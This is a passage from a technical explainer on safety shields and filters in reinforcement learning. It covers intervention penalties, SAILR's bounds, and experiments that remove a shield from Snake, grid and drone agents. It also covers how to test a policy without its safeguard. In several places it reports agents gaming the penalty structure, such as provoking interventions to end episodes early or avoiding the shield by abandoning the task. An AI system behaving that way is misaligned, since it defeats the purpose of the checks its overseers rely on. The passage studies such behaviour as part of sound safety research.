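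Even the table depends on correct labels. In an example from Shperberg and colleagues, one wrong action leads into a chain of states that ends in disaster whatever the agent does next. If the agent labels its last action as the cause, the table blocks an action that made no difference and still allows the fatal one. The wrong entry also stays in the table, because the agent never tries the blocked action again. Shperberg and colleagues propose running a simulator backwards to find the step after which the disaster was unavoidable, or asking experts to investigate, as they do after aircraft accidents.

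Ten agents that shared a table reached the best policy about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables, because each learned from the others' catastrophes. But a wrong entry in the shared table would restrict all ten.

### How to test a block

A safeguard that learns from nearby evidence can lift a mistaken block without anyone trying the blocked action. In the corridor, cell 5 was off limits until a reading in cell 4 cleared it. This works only where something like the limit $L$ connects the two places. A safeguard gets no such evidence if it estimates every state separately or if its agent never goes near the boundary.

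For other blocks, the trainer first needs to know why each one exists. The log can record whether an action was blocked because of an accident, a calculation from the model, or a lack of data. Blocks due to a lack of data are the best candidates for testing, particularly where the agent often proposes the action and the likely gain is large.

Blocked actions are easiest to test in a simulator. The simulator has to differ from the model that produced the block, or it will repeat any error that model made. If an action looks safe there, a supervised trial on the real system is a sensible next step before the trainer permits it everywhere.

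Existing data may be enough to show that some blocked actions are safe, without a new trial. For example, human operators or an older controller may have taken a blocked action many times without trouble. Records of accidents alone can't correct an over-cautious filter, so the training data should also include actions that came close to the limit and turned out to be safe. A classifier trained on a person's blocks needs these examples too, because it also copies the unnecessary blocks.

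The rest requires cautious testing on the real system. The trainer picks an action whose worst plausible outcome is recoverable, starts from a state with a certified way back, keeps a backup controller ready, and reduces speed or force if the task allows. If outcomes vary, one success proves little, so the trainer has to repeat the trial many times.

Widening the region changes the safeguard, so the training code has to discard or recompute any records of proposed actions that are no longer valid. The intervention rate also falls, even if the policy hasn't changed, because the safeguard blocks fewer of the same proposals. To tell whether the policy itself has become safer, the trainer has to apply the same version of the safeguard's check to proposals from before and after the change.

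## Teaching the policy to do without the safeguard, and testing it

Even a policy that makes few unsafe proposals has only ever acted where a safeguard caught its mistakes, so good results in training do not show how it would behave without one.

### When dependence matters

If the training data records the proposed actions and interventions carry no penalty, turning right beside the stairwell is worth as much as going ahead, so the trained policy may choose either. With the safeguard off, turning right sends the robot down the stairs. The training itself worked correctly, because the policy is optimal for the problem represented in its data.

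Masking and recording the executed action also make the policy dependent on the safeguard, because they provide no data on the right turn. Even a policy that never proposes the turn may be unable to recover if someone bumps the robot towards the stairs.

None of this matters if the same safeguard stays on, with the same rules and speed, for as long as the system runs. But the person who supervised training may go home, a sensor that the filter needs may break, or a filter that checked every action in training may check only every tenth one on slower hardware. Some safeguards also require too much computation to keep using after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) used one that planned ahead at every step, and each training run with it took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

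A designer may also want to remove the safeguard, and Carr and colleagues give two reasons. The shield may be so cautious that it limits performance in a task where an occasional accident is unfortunate but not critical, and a neural network is easier to verify formally if the analysis doesn't include a shield.

### What an intervention should cost

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each intervention, either a constant $p$ or an amount that grows with the size of the correction, such as $\alpha \lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$.

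A constant penalty is the same for a slight correction as for a large one. A penalty proportional to the squared correction is very small near the boundary, which is a problem if the safeguard will later be removed. Suppose a policy's proposed actions have a mean exactly on the boundary and a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of them lie outside, but the average squared correction is only 0.005 per step, so with $\alpha = 1$ the agent has little reason to move further inside. A constant penalty of 1 per correction would average 0.5 per step. These small oversteps do no harm while the safeguard corrects them, but half of the policy's actions will cross the boundary once it is removed.

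The size of the penalty matters at least as much as its form. Suppose a short route gives the robot 5 more reward per trip than a detour but triggers the safeguard on 10 per cent of trips. A penalty of $p$ lowers the average reward on the short route by $0.1p$ per trip, so the robot abandons that route once $p$ exceeds 50.

Whether it should abandon the route depends on what those interventions prevent. Suppose a fall reduces the robot's total reward by 100. If every intervention prevents a fall, the unguarded robot would lose an average of 10 per trip on the short route to gain 5, so the detour is better. If the safeguard is cautious and only one intervention in five prevents a fall, the expected loss is 2, and the short route is still better by 3. Penalties of 100 and 20 per intervention, respectively, give the same results. For a policy that will run without the safeguard, a sensible starting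 point for the penalty is therefore the harm that an average intervention prevents, which a trainer can estimate by allowing a sample of the blocked actions in a simulator. If the policy will keep its safeguard, the penalty should instead reflect the harm the intervention itself causes, such as lost time or worn brakes, which may be close to zero.

The usable range of penalties for triggering the safeguard can be narrow. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to reach the correct button among moving obstacles, with a shield that stopped the robot when necessary. A constant penalty of 0.01 left the number of interventions unchanged. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its reward collapsed. A low intervention count can therefore come from an agent that has learned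 to stay out of trouble by not doing its task.

One alternative is to set a limit on interventions and let the algorithm adjust the penalty until the agent meets the limit. Thumm and colleagues also tried this on a robot arm working near a person, but the algorithm never found a policy that both did the task well and needed few interventions, even after a long search for good settings.

A second check did work on the arm. Before each action, software tested whether the whole movement might trigger an emergency stop. If so, it substituted a random movement that passed the test, or else aimed for a nearby point. Emergency stops fell from 2.5 per cent of steps to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance. This makes the arm more pleasant to work beside, but it isn't evidence that the policy has become safer. The policy may propose as many risky movements as before, because the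 second check replaces them before they reach the first check, where they would be counted.

### SAILR: ending the episode at the first intervention

Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, for a policy that will eventually run alone. It needs a backup policy $\mu$ that is reasonably safe from the starting state, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup policy acts from then on. The safeguard intervenes when

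$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the same probability if the backup policy also picks the current action, and $\eta$ is a threshold. The difference is called an advantage, though here a high one is bad.

Recovery RL, described earlier, compares the risk itself with a threshold, which leads to different decisions from the advantage rule when the agent is already in danger. Suppose a skidding robot proposes a swerve that fails with probability 0.7, while the backup policy would fail with probability 0.9. With a threshold of 0.3 on the risk itself, the backup policy takes control, and the probability of failure rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The advantage rule instead uses the swerve's risk minus the backup policy's risk, which is −0.2, so the swerve goes ahead.

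When the rule triggers, the backup policy takes the machine to safety, but the learner's episode ends at that moment. The stored record contains the state, the proposed action, a penalty of $-p$ in place of any reward, and a marker that nothing follows. An ordinary algorithm, PPO in the experiments, then learns from these altered episodes as if no safety problem existed. The trainer can use the steps taken under the backup policy to improve $\bar Q$.

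With ordinary penalised records, an agent that the safeguard steers to the door still gets most of the credit for arriving. SAILR removes that credit, so in the three-action example, proposing C would be worth $-p$ however good the safeguard's substitute was.

This works only if ending the episode lowers the agent's return. SAILR's theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so ending early can never raise the return. The delivery robot breaks this assumption because it receives −1 for each ordinary step. Twenty steps from the door, with $\gamma = 0.9$, its best possible return is about −7.3. An intervention that ends the episode with a penalty of 1 gives a return of −1, so the robot would learn to provoke one. A penalty above 10 would prevent this, because even walking forever gives a return no lower than −10.

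### What SAILR guarantees

Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy whose return in the altered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds on what it does in the real task without any safeguard. The first limits its discounted probability of failure:

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start, and $\sigma$ allows for a $\bar Q$ that is too optimistic. The second bound limits how far the return falls short of that of any other policy $\pi^*$:

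$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \Big(p + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger an intervention. If the best way to do the task needs actions that the rule refuses, the agent won't find it.

The first bound comes from considering two ways $\hat\pi$ can reach an unsafe state when it runs alone. In the first, it takes only actions the rule would have permitted. The guarded agent could have failed in the same way, so its failure probability bounds the probability of this case. In the second, $\hat\pi$ takes at least one action the rule would have refused. In the altered problem, each such action lowers the expected return by at least $p$ compared with a policy that picks a permitted action instead, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take one with probability at most $\varepsilon/p$.

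The bound is hard to keep below 1, and a bound on a probability rules out nothing at 1 or above. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of up to 1, returns can reach 100. A policy that falls short of the best by 1 has $\varepsilon = 1$, and with a penalty of $p = 1$ the last term alone is 1. Raising $p$ to 20 cuts that term to 0.05 and raises the factor in the second bound only from 101 to 120, but very large penalties make the gradient estimates noisy. The threshold $\eta$ is a bigger obstacle because it is multiplied by 100. Wagener and colleagues used $\eta = 0.08$ with a learned $\bar Q$, which adds 8 to the bound.

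The rule must also leave at least one action permitted wherever it refuses others, a condition that matters in practice. Suppose one step gives a reward of 1 but leads into a dead end where the rule refuses every action, while the alternative gives no reward. With $p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the dead end is worth $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the best policy in the altered problem enters it. Without the safeguard, that policy then continues to the accident. A higher penalty solves this small case, but not one where the dead end is much further away. If the dead end takes 250 steps to reach, discounting shrinks a penalty of 10 to 0.81, so entering it is still worth more than the alternative.

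### SAILR in two simulated tasks

In the first test, a point-shaped robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. The backup policy braked the robot. In the second, a two-legged "half-cheetah" earned reward for running fast but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three algorithms that limit expected cost, using ten random seeds for the robot and eight for the half-cheetah.

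Agents trained with SAILR broke the rules far less often during training than those trained with the three alternatives, by orders of magnitude on the runner. After training, the robot also did better than the alternatives with its safeguard removed. The runner earned about as much reward as it did with Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation.

Wagener and colleagues also compared two safeguards on the runner. One looked a single step ahead and intervened if the body was about to leave a slightly narrowed range. The other planned 16 steps ahead. The one-step safeguard allowed no violations in training, but its policies were consistently unsafe when they ran alone, while policies trained with the planner were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step check often reacted when no action could still avoid an intervention, which is the dead-end problem. Their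 tests of different penalties fit this explanation. With the planner, any penalty above zero was enough for the policy to learn safe behaviour, whereas the one-step check needed a fairly large one. With both safeguards, larger penalties made the policy safer when it ran alone but lowered its return.

The planner used $\eta = 0.2$, for which the bound is far above 1, so the theorem does not guarantee this good experimental result. The result also depended on a deliberate margin in the main tests, where the estimated cost began to rise before the agent reached the forbidden region. When the point robot's $\bar Q$ counted only actual violations and its model had the mass wrong by half, violations accumulated during training and the policy got worse.

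### Removing the shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent can learn a safe policy under a shield. Their agent controls one of two snakes in a version of the computer game Snake, and wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, unless every alternative is worse.

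A deep Q-learning agent was trained for 270,000 steps in four ways. Strict shields blocked actions with a collision risk above 1 per cent, and a loose shield blocked those above 50 per cent. In two of the four ways, the agent received a reward of −100 for each blocked action, the same as for losing the game. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

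| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

During training, all the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one. In the final games, the four policies performed about equally well with a shield. Without a shield, the agent that had trained without one, crashing repeatedly, was clearly the best, and the penalty closed less than half of the gap. A gap of 94 wins in 1,000 games is too large to be chance in the games, but the table appears to report only one trained policy per row, so chance in training could still explain it.

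Könighofer and colleagues suspect the penalty came too early. It punished actions that might lead to a collision some moves later, but the agent never experienced the collision that would have connected the penalty to those actions. The reward in these games also encouraged the snake to take risks. With a reward that encouraged more caution, the strict shield with penalties cut crashes markedly, though the agent trained without a shield still did best when run without one. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a policy trained under a shield still needs the shield after training.

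Carr and colleagues got a more hopeful result by letting the agent keep learning as they removed the shield. They trained a REINFORCE agent under a shield for 1,000 episodes on six grid tasks, then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six tasks.

| | Violations during 5,000 training episodes | Violations after training |
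|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

(Carr and colleagues do not make clear how many episodes the last column covers, so its rows are comparable only with each other.)

After the sudden switch-off, almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes contained a violation. Fading the shield out led to far fewer. If an agent proposes a forbidden action in one episode in five and the shield still stops 95 per cent of them, the agent has an accident in one episode in a hundred. It gets a few first-hand examples of harm while most of its episodes still succeed. The shield was still active part of the time, which explains some of the difference in the middle column but not the five violations at the end.

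Shielded training produced a worse final policy than unshielded training in Snake but a better one in the grids, even after the shield was suddenly switched off. The results probably differ for two reasons. Carr and colleagues' grid agents could keep learning from their accidents once the shield was off, while the Snake policies were tested without further training. The grid tasks were also so hard without a shield that the unshielded agents often failed to learn them, whereas the unshielded snake won 87 per cent of its games.

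Fading the shield still requires some accidents. This is acceptable in a simulator, or where the shield prevents only inconvenience, but not when a real robot could fall down a stairwell.

### A drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues deliberately kept their filter on, but also measured what happened without it. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so tracking it perfectly would violate the limits. The reward was highest when the quadrotor was exactly on the figure, and the maximum total was 250.

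The experiments used PPO with five random seeds per setting and tested each policy from 100 starting points. The agents in the last four rows of the table trained with a predictive filter and started each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. They received a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction, while the agent in the second row instead received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation.

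| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 | 202 |

The best penalty setting for a drone that keeps its filter was α = 1, but the resulting policy lost 85 per cent of its return when the filter was removed. With α = 10, the average return was about 3 points lower with the filter on but did not change when the filter was removed. The trainer therefore needs to know whether the drone will keep its filter before choosing the penalty, because returns measured only with the filter on don't show this difference between the policies.

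However, whatever its return, every policy in the table broke the limits when it flew without the filter, even those with the largest penalties. Larger penalties did reduce the number of violations. At $\alpha = 10$, the standard deviation was 50 without the filter and 14 with it, so some of the unfiltered flights went badly.

The first two rows show the opposite mismatch, in which policies trained without a filter earned lower returns when one was added, as Huang and colleagues' robot arm did. The policies kept trying to leave the permitted space and the filter kept stopping them, which made the control jerky. Training with the filter avoided this and cut violations during training from 83 per cent of steps to 0.2 per cent, but each step took about five times as much computing time.

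The policies were trained in a simulator with added noise, and each then flew the real drone through a slower figure five times. The best policy, again with $\alpha = 1$, scored 316 out of 375. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 264, but one trained with no filter and a penalty of 1 for each violation scored 312, so the penalty alone gave most of the improvement. The filter was on during all of these flights, so they support training with a filter that stays on afterwards, but they don't show how any of the policies would fly without it.

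### Testing the policy alone

The first test needs no simulator and puts nothing at risk. The trainer freezes the policy, runs it with the safeguard on, and counts the episodes that contain at least one intervention or accident. Until the first intervention, an episode unfolds just as it would without the safeguard. An episode with no intervention or accident would therefore also have been accident-free without the safeguard, so the share of episodes with either one is an upper limit on the accident rate without it. This argument is a step in SAILR's proof, and it holds even if the safeguard is poor.

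Suppose 12 of 1,000 test episodes contain an intervention and none contains an accident. The estimated upper limit on the accident rate without the safeguard is then 1.2 per cent of episodes, or 1.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit holds only if the test episodes resemble real use and the policy receives no information about the safeguard that it will later lack. If the safeguard masks forbidden actions, the trainer has to sample from the unmasked policy and count any forbidden choice as an intervention.

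The limit will often be too loose to be useful, because a cautious safeguard interrupts many episodes that would have ended well. The next test is to run the same frozen policy without the safeguard in a simulator, from the same starting states and with the same random disturbances. Comparing the pairs of runs shows which interventions prevented an accident and which were unnecessary, and gives the figure needed to set the penalty for another round of training. The drone with $\alpha = 10$ shows why the trainer should record violations and return separately.

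Runs from ordinary starting states may rarely reach states where the policy is weak. Suppose 2 per cent of episodes come close to the boundary, and the policy fails in 30 per cent of those. The overall failure rate is then 0.6 per cent, and 300 ordinary runs would show no failures about 16 per cent of the time. Starting 300 runs close to the boundary would produce about 90 failures.

The safeguard can help choose these starting states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random state before each training episode and keep it only if the filter can find a safe plan from there. For a test, the trainer can keep the states that narrowly pass this check. A failure from one of these states can be attributed to the policy, because a safe plan existed. These results should be reported in a separate column because they measure how well the policy recovers, not how often it will need to.

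If the safeguard will still be present after training but slower or less reliable, the trainer can simulate that too, by delaying its corrections or dropping a random share of them. A policy may perform well when it loses one correction in a hundred but fail badly when every correction arrives a fifth of a second late.

A clean result needs a margin of error. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

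$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives the earlier figure of about 1 per cent for 300 runs. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. If neither the policy nor the simulator contains any randomness, 300 runs from 30 starting states include only 30 distinct runs, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent. Any number of runs with one policy tests only that policy. To judge a training method, the trainer has to repeat the whole process with several random seeds and report the results for each policy separately, since an average can hide a policy that fails half the time.

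The test results apply only to the frozen policy. A policy that keeps learning can forget to avoid old mistakes, as Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent did, so it needs either its safeguard restored or the tests repeated.
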